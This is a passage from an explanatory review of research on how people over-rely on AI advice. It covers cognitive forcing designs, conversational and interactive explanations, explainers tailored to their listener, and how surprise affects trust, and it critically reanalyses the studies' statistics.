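| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI gave bad advice, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people with no AI found it, so the bad advice still made people much less likely to find the right ingredient.

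Forcing also left overall accuracy about the same, possibly because it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. People in the forcing designs averaged 57% on all questions but only 27% on the quarter where the AI was wrong, so they must have found the main source about 67% of the time when the AI was right. The same calculation gives 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the true drop could be zero.

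If the estimate is right, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by about four points, because the small losses on its many good suggestions would outweigh the large gains on its few bad ones. A bank might still want forcing if the model's mistakes cost much more than the officers' mistakes.

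### Did people think harder?

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the fall in overreliance to more analytical thinking, but each design could reduce overreliance without it. Someone who never clicks the button has no advice to follow, and people who answer first may anchor on their own answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. By contrast, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, cite warnings from several studies that gains from asking for an answer first may come from people agreeing more with the AI, even when it is wrong, rather than from better thinking.

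Participants in the meal experiment did not report working harder with forcing. They rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with it and 2.86 without. People may be poor judges of their own effort, but researchers have few other ways to measure it. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say that no simple method exists for assessing how much people think about such decisions, and propose developing a questionnaire.

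The more participants in this experiment trusted the system and wanted to use it often, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task difficult tended to be better at finding the main carbohydrate source in those cases. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between making an interface people like and protecting them from the AI's mistakes.

The evidence for that trade-off comes mostly from differences between people rather than between designs. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without, and average preference was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. Participants also gave their ratings after answering the questions. High trust may have led to overreliance, but overreliance may also have kept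 trust high, because someone who followed the AI's mistakes without noticing them had no reason to trust it less.

Outside an experiment, people can stop using a tool they dislike. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that people typically abandon consumer software that demands mental effort, no matter how much it improves their decisions. Professionals who make high-stakes decisions may be more patient.

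### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing helped some people more than others. They measured need for cognition with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition, explanation at once | High, forcing | Low need for cognition, explanation at once | Low, forcing |
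|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made the best swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

They conclude that forcing benefited people high in need for cognition more. This is true of the best swap, where the gain was significant for the high group (2% to 11%) but not for the low group (3% to 6%). But both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at finding the main source.

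As in the experiment with marked X-rays, the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The gains in best swaps differ by six points, with a margin of error of about eight, calculated from the reported test statistics. The gains in finding the main source differ by four points, with a margin of about 15. The two groups may therefore have benefited equally, or people who enjoy thinking may have benefited considerably more.

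The groups may have seemed to differ on one measure and not the other because of how the task was set up. Anyone who overruled the AI's choice of ingredient still had to pick the best of ten replacements, and the AI's suggestions didn't help because they were meant for a different ingredient. With forcing, people in the high group who had found the main source went on to choose the best replacement about 38% of the time (11 ÷ 29), compared with about 23% in the low group (6 ÷ 26). Both groups were about as likely to catch the AI's mistake, but the high group seems to have been better at working out what to do next, perhaps because they knew more about food or tried harder.

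The last row of the table shows that when the explanation appeared at once, people who enjoy thinking chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people who don't. But the people who don't enjoy thinking were no better at finding the right ingredient. They chose some other wrong ingredient in 38% of these cases, compared with 16% for those who do. Some of them may have been answering carelessly. If so, the questionnaire partly separated people by how seriously they took the task.

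The researchers had already excluded 49 of their 260 recruits, who on more than 55% of the questions had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. That is a sensible way to clean up online data, but it probably also removed many of the people least willing to think, who are the ones forcing is supposed to reach.

### Does the trait matter in lending?

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that earlier research found that people high in need for cognition make better decisions with AI support, and benefit more from cognitive forcing or from seeing an explanation without a recommendation. The meal experiment fits the first finding. Across the AI designs, people high in need for cognition made the best swap 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those low in it.

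Cau and Spano did not find this pattern when they gave 288 people eight loan applications to approve or reject. Some people had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and others also saw an explanation based on examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. People low and high in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or in *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands. Both groups considered the applicant's details most important, then the explanation, then the information about the AI.

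Cau and Spano deliberately showed all the advice at once, without forcing, so we can't tell from their experiment whether forcing favours one group. It does show that the trait doesn't reliably predict who will do well with an AI. They suggest the trait matters less as tasks become more complex. That is possible, but it may also be that extra thought achieves less on a loan decision because it is harder to check than a meal.

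Their participants also found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but counterfactuals reduced cognitive load when the AI was right. This suggests that an explanation can be harder to understand without taking more effort to use.

### Showing half an explanation

An interface can also make people think by giving a *partial explanation*, which shows part of the AI's solution and leaves the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in 2025 in the proofreading experiment described earlier and in another where 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second experiment, the AI suggested a path with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

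Partial explanations made people rely less on wrong AI answers than no explanation did, and full explanations reduced that reliance further, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The cost-benefit account would predict this. A designer who already has a full explanation that people can check would have no good reason to show only part of it.

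### Questions about an AI's plan

The meal experiment involved one small decision at a time, but people now often ask an AI for a long document. Many tools first show a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan would help people notice its faults. In mid-2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three plans contained a deliberate error, which carried through to the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

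After a first look, participants went straight on to their final assessment or answered one of these prompts:

- *Assumptions*: choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in order to include it, either by picking from a list or by writing an answer.
- *What if*: choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both*, one after the other.

In a separate set of interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a particular step, which turned out to depend on information the AI had never had.

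People who answered the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered the what-if prompt accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish that either prompt is better than none. Answering both prompts didn't detectably reduce overreliance, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone.

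Even the advantage of the assumptions prompt is in some doubt. In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues adjust for differences between participants and tasks, and accuracy becomes 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the main results. People also do better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones in the appendix, but worse in the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in the adjusted analysis, but they describe the two sets of results as consistent.

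One result in the appendix would hold even with such a mix-up. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the prompts' effect on accuracy depended on participants' characteristics, including need for cognition, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.27). This is a more direct test than comparing separate results for high and low groups, but with only about 50 people per prompt, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

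### Where forcing failed

In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 373 participants judged the risk that patients in psychiatric emergencies would become violent, with recommendations from a biased AI. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI introduced into people's decisions, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

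One possible reason is that people can't check a prediction about violence or a loan when they make the decision, whereas they could see in the photographs of meals what the AI had missed. A pause gives people time to consult their own judgement, which won't help much if they share the AI's bias or have no better basis for an answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no benefit from forcing in their own experiment, which used warnings instead of explanations. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a poor choice, such as an overpriced hotel with lower ratings. People followed these recommendations 71.7% of the time without any protection, and 53.7% when a separate program warned them in real time. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which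 was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Each group had only 30 people, so the written response may have weakened the warning or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

*Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing users to think harder appeared to worsen automation bias, and connects this with "alert fatigue", where doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. A loan officer who has to click through the same question on every file might soon stop reading it.

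### Does forcing widen the gap between users?

An intervention can help everyone and still increase inequality, if those who were already doing well gain the most. Public health researchers worry about this with health campaigns, and Buçinca and colleagues raise the same concern about forcing. In their experiment, people high in need for cognition were already more accurate. If forcing helps them more, a bank that introduces it would widen the gap in accuracy between its more and less thoughtful officers. Applicants can't choose who handles their file, so those assigned a less thoughtful officer would be at a greater disadvantage.

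The effect on overall accuracy was small. With explanations shown at once, the high group made the best swap on 44% of all questions and the low group on 25%, a gap of 19 points. With forcing, the figures were 43% and 21%, a gap of 22 points. For finding the main source, the gap grew from 21 points to 24. No change within either group was significant, and a three-point increase could easily be due to chance. The worry is reasonable but has little evidence behind it, since the psychiatric experiment gives it some support and the writing-plan experiment gives it none.

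Buçinca and colleagues suggest using stricter forcing with people low in need for cognition, who might both benefit from it and accept it. In their experiment, these people trusted the system equally with and without forcing, at 3.93 out of 5. Among people high in need for cognition, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing, and their wish to use the system often also fell. But the experiment didn't test a stricter design, and the psychiatric result makes it doubtful that more forcing would help. An employer would also have to give staff a personality test and make the software more demanding for some of them, which staff might reasonably resent.

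They also suggest using forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to improve the result. This would save time and might reduce alert fatigue, but it requires a way to predict when a particular person is about to follow bad advice.

### Paying people to find errors

Forcing makes everyone stop, whether or not they see any point in it, but an employer can also give people a reason to look for mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in the maze experiments by paying more for correct answers. Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, instead rewarded people for identifying and correcting an algorithm's biased predictions. In their first experiment, this reduced bias compared with no reward for corrections, and people's predictions were no less accurate.

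That second result matters because paying people to find errors can encourage them to see errors that aren't there. Suppose a bank pays an officer $5 for each of the model's mistakes that the officer corrects, and nothing otherwise. The officer would earn the most by overruling the model on every file. If the model is right 80% of the time, the officer would be paid for 20 files in 100 and get the other 80 wrong. To prevent this, the bank would need to charge for false alarms as well, or pay for every correct decision, whether the officer agreed with the model or overruled it.

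In Li and Fan's second experiment, paying people to correct bias worked better than paying them for accuracy, and the advantage was larger for people high in need for cognition. So a reward might widen the same gap as forcing. But this result compares two rewards, so it doesn't show that people low in need for cognition would ignore money altogether. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022), a psychology experiment without AI, found that rewards made people use more effortful decision strategies largely regardless of how much they enjoyed thinking. People who dislike effort may need a simple reward for being right, while those who enjoy it can also use a subtler one for finding bias.

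Money only partly solves the problem. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with AI assistance, describes a study by Shaw and Nave in which financial incentives raised the rate at which people overrode a faulty AI from 20.0% to 42.3%. Overriding was more common among people higher in need for cognition and less common among those who trusted AI more. Even with both incentives and feedback, participants were 44 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Some may have looked for a mistake and failed to find one, and a bonus or a 30-second wait would not fix that.

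## Do explanations that respond to the user work better than fixed ones?

People who look for a mistake in an explanation and don't find it may need to ask another question, which a fixed explanation doesn't allow. For example, a loan officer who suspects that a model has undervalued an applicant's new job may want to know what the model would have predicted if the applicant had held the job for years. A colleague could answer that question, but the officer can't find the answer in a SHAP chart.

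Explanations can respond to users in three ways:

- *Exploration*: the user chooses what to look at or asks questions, for example with a what-if tool or a chatbot. The model stays the same.
- *Correction*: the user points out which of the model's reasons are wrong, and the model changes.
- *Adaptation*: the system changes the explanation to suit what it has recorded or guessed about the user.

Letting users explore an explanation only helps those who can think of useful questions, and letting them correct the model only helps if they are right where the model is wrong. Adapting the explanation to users demands less of them, but the system has to gather information about them.

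### Explaining as a joint activity

When one person explains something to another, the listener may nod, frown, interrupt or repeat a point back slightly wrong, and the speaker uses these reactions to decide what to say next. Some linguists, psychologists and computer scientists therefore see explaining as a joint activity in which both people build the understanding.

On this view, the speaker watches throughout the conversation for signs of what the listener has grasped (*monitoring*) and adjusts the help to match (*scaffolding*). The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them, by doing the parts the child can't manage and helping less as the child improves. The speaker compares an estimate of what the listener understands with what the listener needs to understand, and chooses the next remark to close the gap.

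A user's goal can also change during an explanation. A refused applicant may first ask why the model rejected her, learn that she has no credit history, and then want to know how to build one. A system that classifies her as a novice at the start and gives her text written for novices personalises its explanation, but it doesn't monitor her for changes like this.

Monitoring can prevent many errors. In an experiment by the psychologists Clark and Krych, one person told another how to build Lego models, and pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But it is easier to see whether someone is following building instructions than whether they understand a decision. A chatbot receives only what the user types, and "yes, I see" is weak evidence of understanding, because people feel some pressure to show that they have understood. Software may have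 an advantage here, since Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

### A dashboard and three chat assistants

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He and colleagues tested whether conversation helps people use explanations of a lending model. Each of the 306 online participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the model's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten. More than three-quarters had no background in machine learning. There were five groups of about 61 people:

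- *No explanation*: participants saw only the prediction.
- *Dashboard*: they could open five tabs. These held a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a path through a decision tree, and a chart of how predictions change with one feature in general.
- *Scripted chat*: an assistant offered the same five explanations through buttons and menus.
- *Scripted chat with feedback*: the assistant also compared the model's reasons with the three features that the participant had relied on most.
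- *GPT-4 chat*: participants could type any question, and GPT-4 ran a suitable explanation method and put the result into words.

The last two rows of the table use the rates defined earlier for how often people rightly switched to the model's answer and how often they rightly kept their own.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with feedback | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
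| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

All four kinds of explanation made people follow the model more, including when it was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% they would have got by accepting every prediction. People with the GPT-4 chat spent almost three times as long on the task as people with no explanation, and gave up nearly all their correct answers when the model contradicted them. Their relative self-reliance was significantly lower than that of people with the dashboard.

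The statistical tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation gave users a better understanding of the system, and more trust in it, than the dashboard did. Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. On the objective measure, the match between participants' top three features and SHAP's ranking, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. On one of three trust scales, which measures how understandable and predictable people find the system, people gave higher ratings with explanations than without, but ratings again did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats.

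The dashboard also responds to its user, who chooses which tab to open and can edit an application to see what happens. The experiment therefore compares several ways of exploring a model and can't show whether any of them is better than a single fixed chart.

Participants' use of the GPT-4 chat suggests some reasons for its poor results. They typed 1,946 messages, about three per application, and some asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. They opened the chart of a feature's general effect 3.6 times on average, compared with about 14 times in the scripted chats. This chart was the only one of the five explanations that showed how the model behaved beyond a single application. However, He and colleagues recruited this group after the others, so the groups may have differed from the start. A newer model than GPT-4 might also explain the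 results more clearly or argue for them more persuasively.

### Feeling informed and following the model

Among participants who were given explanations, those who felt they understood the important features better tended to be less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (a correlation of −0.29 with "relative self-reliance"). Feeling that they understood had almost no correlation with overall accuracy (0.05). He et al. suspect the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

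Participants' general tendency to trust automation probably explains only a small part of the link. It was related both to how much they said they understood and to how much they followed the model, but going by the published correlations, controlling for it would only weaken the link from −0.29 to about −0.25. The direction of the effect is less certain. Participants rated their understanding at the end, so some may have felt that they understood the model because they had spent the session agreeing with it.

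People whose chosen features matched SHAP's ranking more closely were more accurate (0.33), but they also gave up more correct answers (−0.30). The measure of understanding may be partly responsible, because it can't distinguish someone who knows the model's reasons from someone who has adopted them. A loan officer who knows that the model relies too heavily on credit history, and deliberately looks at income instead, would get a low score.

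### Clinicians who question the evidence

Professionals may ask better questions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called AICare with 16 hospital staff in China, including senior doctors, nurses and medical students. Thirteen worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) and estimated patients' risk of dying within a year. The other three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. Each participant judged five past cases with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same kind of records.

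AICare drew a curve of the patient's estimated risk over successive visits. Clinicians could hover over a visit to see the test results, search a ranked list of risk factors, lay the history of one factor over the risk curve, and compare the patient with others. A language model summarised the findings. Clinicians could choose what to view, but they couldn't enter a different test result to see how the risk would change, or correct the model.

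With AICare, participants' confidence in their judgements rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and their reported mental workload fell significantly, from 47 to 42 out of 100. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight nephrology staff, whose scores rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The plain summary contained no AI prediction, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations or the interaction contributed to these changes.

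Screen recordings of nine senior and three junior participants showed that the seniors hovered over the risk curve more often (an average of 2.1 times against 0.6) and moved more often between past trends and current results (1.7 against 0.4). Seniors took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it, and juniors took about a third less time, but neither change was significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors used the system to test the AI's logic, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis.

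Some interviews support the first half of this claim. One chief physician noticed that the written summary cited a digestive disease when the patient's record showed none. She caught the error because she could check the summary against the record, much as a highlighted path lets someone check a maze solution. Another doctor said the AI's emphasis on sodium and a hormone she didn't usually consider had broadened her thinking.

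The evidence for a contrast between juniors and seniors is much weaker. It comes from only three juniors, and participants may have hovered over charts because they were hard to read, as several complained. The junior and senior labels are also doubtful. The paper defines juniors as people with five years' experience or less and counts three among the eight nephrology staff in the accuracy comparison, but its list of participants shows only one who fits. The totals work out if the paper counted two nurses, each with 11 to 15 years' experience, as junior. If so, the recordings may instead show a difference between doctors and nurses.

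In the accuracy comparison, the five seniors made 14 correct judgements out of 25 without AICare and 20 with it, while the three juniors made 11 out of 15 without it and 9 with it. Across the whole study, juniors' confidence rose by 0.7 points and seniors' by 0.2. The juniors' decline was only two judgements, which is weak evidence that AICare made them less accurate, but a tool that made less experienced staff more confident and less accurate would be dangerous.

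### Correcting the model's reasons

Users can do more with an explanation if they can change what it shows. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on an early text classifier in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their program, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It showed which words had led to each prediction, with a bar for each word's importance. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up and down.

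The classifier estimates how typical each word is of each folder:

probability of a word = (its count + its extra) ÷ (all counts + all extras)

The count is how often the word has appeared in that folder's messages. The extra is usually 1, so that a word that hasn't yet appeared in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose the classifier tracks ten words, which have appeared 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" has appeared once. Its probability is (1 + 1) ÷ (40 + 10), or 4%. If a user who knows that the word is a strong clue drags its bar up and raises its extra to 11, the probability becomes (1 + 11) ÷ (40 + 20), or 20%. This has the same effect as if "goalie" had appeared ten more times in the hockey messages.

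The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They began with 1,185 unsorted messages and five sorted ones in each folder, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could teach the classifier only by labelling messages.

People using the full program, which let them correct the classifier's reasons, labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 for people who could only label. But each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much, and their classifiers scored 0.85 against 0.77 on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Both groups' classifiers used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained them on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Correcting reasons therefore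 seems most useful when there are few labelled examples.

The full program also appeared to improve objective understanding. Participants had to explain why a similar classifier sorted 12 new messages as it did, and those who had used the full program scored 52% higher than the other group. But only they had a chart of the important words during this test, so some of their advantage may have come from reading the answers off it. The experiment also introduced explanations and corrections together, so it can't show which helped.

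Most people know which words relate to hockey, but a loan officer who tells a model to ignore missing credit histories might be fixing a fault or adding one. EluciDebug had an undo button and showed the effect of each change immediately, whereas a loan officer might wait years to learn whether a change had led to better loans. A tool like EluciDebug would also be harder to build for a modern language model, which has no short table of word counts to adjust.

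### Training an explainer to suit its listener

A system can also adapt its explanation to the person. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *rational speech act* model, a theory from linguistics in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

In one example, a man called Bob is thinking of one of three friends. One has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. Bob says "my friend with glasses". This literally describes two of the friends, but most listeners would guess he means the one with only glasses, because he would probably have mentioned the hat if he meant the other.

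The three-step calculation assumes that Bob can say only "glasses" or "hat", and that he chooses each word in proportion to how well it would work on a literal listener.

| Friend | Literal listener's guess on hearing "glasses" | Chance that Bob would say "glasses" for this friend | Guess of a listener who reasons about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses and hat | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Glasses only | 50% | 100% | 75% |
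| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Bob means the friend with both a hat and glasses, "hat" would identify him for certain and "glasses" only half the time, so Bob says "glasses" one time in three. If Bob means the friend with only glasses, "glasses" is the only true thing he can say. Bob is therefore three times as likely to say "glasses" when he means the second friend, so there is a 25% chance that he means the first friend and a 75% chance that he means the second.

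Teneggi and colleagues apply this to models that classify images, such as photographs of birds. The speaker is a neural network that describes the image with a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly: yes". The listener is another network, which sees only the list and has to guess what the classifier predicted. Training goes round in a loop:

1. The speaker writes four candidate lists for each image.
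2. The program gives each list a score and ranks them.
3. The speaker learns to favour the higher-ranked list in each pair. This method, *direct preference optimisation*, is also used to train chatbots on people's preferences.
4. The listener practises guessing predictions from the speaker's new lists, and the loop starts again.

The score that decides the ranking is

score = fidelity + 0.2 × probability that the listener guesses the prediction

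Fidelity is roughly the share of claims that are true of the image, with less credit for correctly saying that a feature is absent. Suppose one list makes six true claims that fit dozens of species, so the listener gives the right one only a 5% chance. It scores 1 + (0.2 × 0.05) = 1.01. A second list makes five true claims and one false one, but leaves the listener 95% sure of the right species. It scores 0.83 + (0.2 × 0.95) = 1.02, so it ranks higher despite the error. In practice, speakers trained with this score made less accurate claims about chest X-rays than speakers trained for fidelity alone, though there was little difference on birds.

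To make the speaker adapt, Teneggi and colleagues gave the artificial listener preferences. The further a list strayed from the listener's preferred topics, the less certain the listener's guesses became, so the speaker gradually learned to keep to those topics. For the X-rays, no real doctors or patients took part, and the listener simulated either a doctor who preferred medical terms or a patient who preferred everyday ones. The speaker adapted to both, and the listener's guesses stayed just as accurate.

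The speaker's claims describe the image, and the score doesn't depend on whether the classifier used the features they mention. A classifier might recognise a bird by the branch it sits on, and the speaker would still be rewarded for describing the bird's yellow belly. The method teaches a system to communicate a prediction clearly, which is only part of explaining it.

### Did it work for people?

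Teneggi and colleagues also tested the lists on 40 people, who learned about five bird species and then identified birds from lists of claims, without seeing the photographs. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The lists came from three speakers. One was trained only for fidelity, and another was also trained to help the listener. The third was trained for a listener who preferred claims about heads, colours and patterns, because most people might find bills and tails hard to judge.

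The adapted speaker did best overall, but results varied between species:

| Species | Trained for fidelity alone | Trained to help the listener | Also adapted to preferred topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

The first list for the goldfinch was true but left out the bird's yellow colour. The adapted list added the goldfinch's black wings and forehead, which distinguish it from the other yellow bird in the test, Wilson's warbler. The warbler's adapted list left out earlier claims about the bill that may have helped people recognise the bird. Each percentage comes from only about 32 answers, so the adapted list's poor result for the warbler could be due to chance.

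This is useful evidence that considering the listener makes descriptions more informative. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because every participant saw lists adapted to the same preferences, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers had also picked species that the artificial listeners identified especially well. The artificial listener recognised the goldfinch from the unadapted lists every time, but people did so about half the time, so testing on simulated listeners cannot replace testing on people.

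### The case for tailoring, and the problem of knowing the user

In the exam experiment described earlier, the kind of explanation that worked best depended on how much people already knew. If that pattern holds up, no single explanation suits everyone. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that prospective users of a planned learning platform for carers wanted it to adapt to a carer's skill and experience. One AI expert called personalised explanation "virtually non-existent" but said that generative AI can write anything from a child's version to technical formulas.

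Different versions are now easy to produce, so the main difficulty is deciding who should get which. In an earlier example, an explanation helped the half of officers who knew finance judge five more files correctly out of 100, but the other half judged three fewer correctly, for an average gain of one file. Suppose the bank adds a second version with the opposite effects on the two groups. If the system gives a share *q* of officers the version that suits them, the average gain is 5*q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 8*q* − 3. The gain is three files when *q* is 75% and one file when it is 50%, which is the same as giving everyone one version. When *q* is 35%, officers judge slightly fewer files correctly on average than they would with no explanation.

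Sorting users correctly is hard. Naqvi and colleagues could not reliably identify who knew about AI from either a literacy test or self-ratings. Measuring need for cognition usually takes a questionnaire, and the trait doesn't reliably predict who will benefit. Users' knowledge also changes as they use a system, so a profile made in an officer's first week may be wrong by the third month.

The system also has to write a text that suits the user's profile. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to adapt explanations of task plans for subject experts, AI experts and people who were neither. Understanding tended to be higher after adaptation. But in a construction example, independent judges correctly identified the intended reader only 49.8% of the time, and explanations for non-experts were among the hardest to recognise. Some of the non-expert versions may have remained too technical,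 although a reader might still benefit from a text that a judge can't classify.

### Pleasing, consistent or persuasive?

A system that learns from users' choices learns what they prefer, which may not be what helps them. In the exam experiment, people usually found the one-sided reasons helpful, although those reasons came from a different model. A system trained on such ratings would write more one-sided reasons. Its designers could instead reward explanations that help people predict the model or catch its errors, but they would have to test users, not just ask what they liked.

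Tailoring can also make explanations inconsistent. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (2025), which plans a system for schools, raises the question of whether fitting explanations to each user could introduce bias or misrepresent the model. It proposes having experts review the explanations and checking them against the model's output. A bank, for example, might tell one refused applicant about her credit history and another about the size of his loan, because it expected each to find that reason clearer. Both statements could be true, but if the applicants compared letters, they would struggle to tell whether the model had treated them alike. The bank could keep a common record of the reasons for every decision and vary only the wording and level of detail.

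A system with information about its listener can also persuade more effectively. Teneggi and colleagues reward their speaker when the listener can identify the model's prediction. A company could use almost the same training loop but reward the speaker when customers accept the prediction. It would need only a record of which explanations had persuaded which customers. He and colleagues warn that persuasive design can lead people to trust an untrustworthy system, though they did not test explanations tailored to deceive.

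Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports that people trusted a lending model most when they could question it, and were more accepting even of a deliberately poor model if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. The study had only 15 participants spread over four kinds of explanation, far too few to support firm conclusions, but it illustrates why designers should check how an explanation affects people's willingness to accept a model's wrong answers. An explanation that improves understanding should reduce that willingness, while one that merely persuades will increase it.

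## How does the situation change what an explanation does?

A loan officer may use the same kind of chart differently from day to day, even if her training and habits stay the same. On Monday the model gives the answer she expected, on Tuesday it surprises her, and on Wednesday part of the file is missing. Researchers can study the effect of these circumstances by assigning people to them at random.

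### Two matches, five or ten

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, used a made-up dating site to vary how closely a system's results matched what users were told to expect. According to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's press release about the experiment, 227 single people in the United States answered questions about their interests and what they wanted in a partner. They were told that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then saw two, five or ten. The researchers also varied whether the site offered a detailed explanation of its matching algorithm, a brief one or none.

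Detailed explanations raised perceived understanding and trust when the site delivered more or fewer matches than the five it had promised, while brief explanations worked better when it delivered exactly five. According to the press release, however, a simple explanation was enough to raise trust among people who got ten matches.

People also wanted to know more when the number of matches surprised them, even pleasantly. Penn State quotes the researchers as suggesting that people with too few matches may think something is wrong with them, while those with too many may worry that their criteria are too broad. This fits van Fraassen's idea that a why-question has a contrast class. Someone who expected five matches and got two wants to know why they got two rather than five, a question that wouldn't arise if they had got five.

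Each of the nine combinations had only about 25 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two of them. The site was fictitious, so there was no right amount of trust to compare people's ratings with. If a system falls short because it is badly made, an explanation that restores trust in it does not help the user.

### A score that is 40 points too low

Surprise can also be a useful warning that the AI is wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in 2022 in a German-language online study with 218 people (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026). Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an AI's suitability score for each, and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the AI's scores were accurate, meaning they matched the average rating of six graduate students in occupational psychology.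 The other three were 40 points too low.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English lowering the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to notice such contradictions and reject the score.

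| Average across all participants | Accurate scores | Scores 40 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was, out of 5 | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm, out of 5 | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the AI's score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

People noticed that something was wrong, and moved further from the wrong scores (27 points on average) than from the accurate ones (about 15 points). But the wrong scores were 40 points too low, so people's ratings must still have been at least 13 points off on average. Some of the movement away from the accurate scores may be reasonable disagreement with six students.

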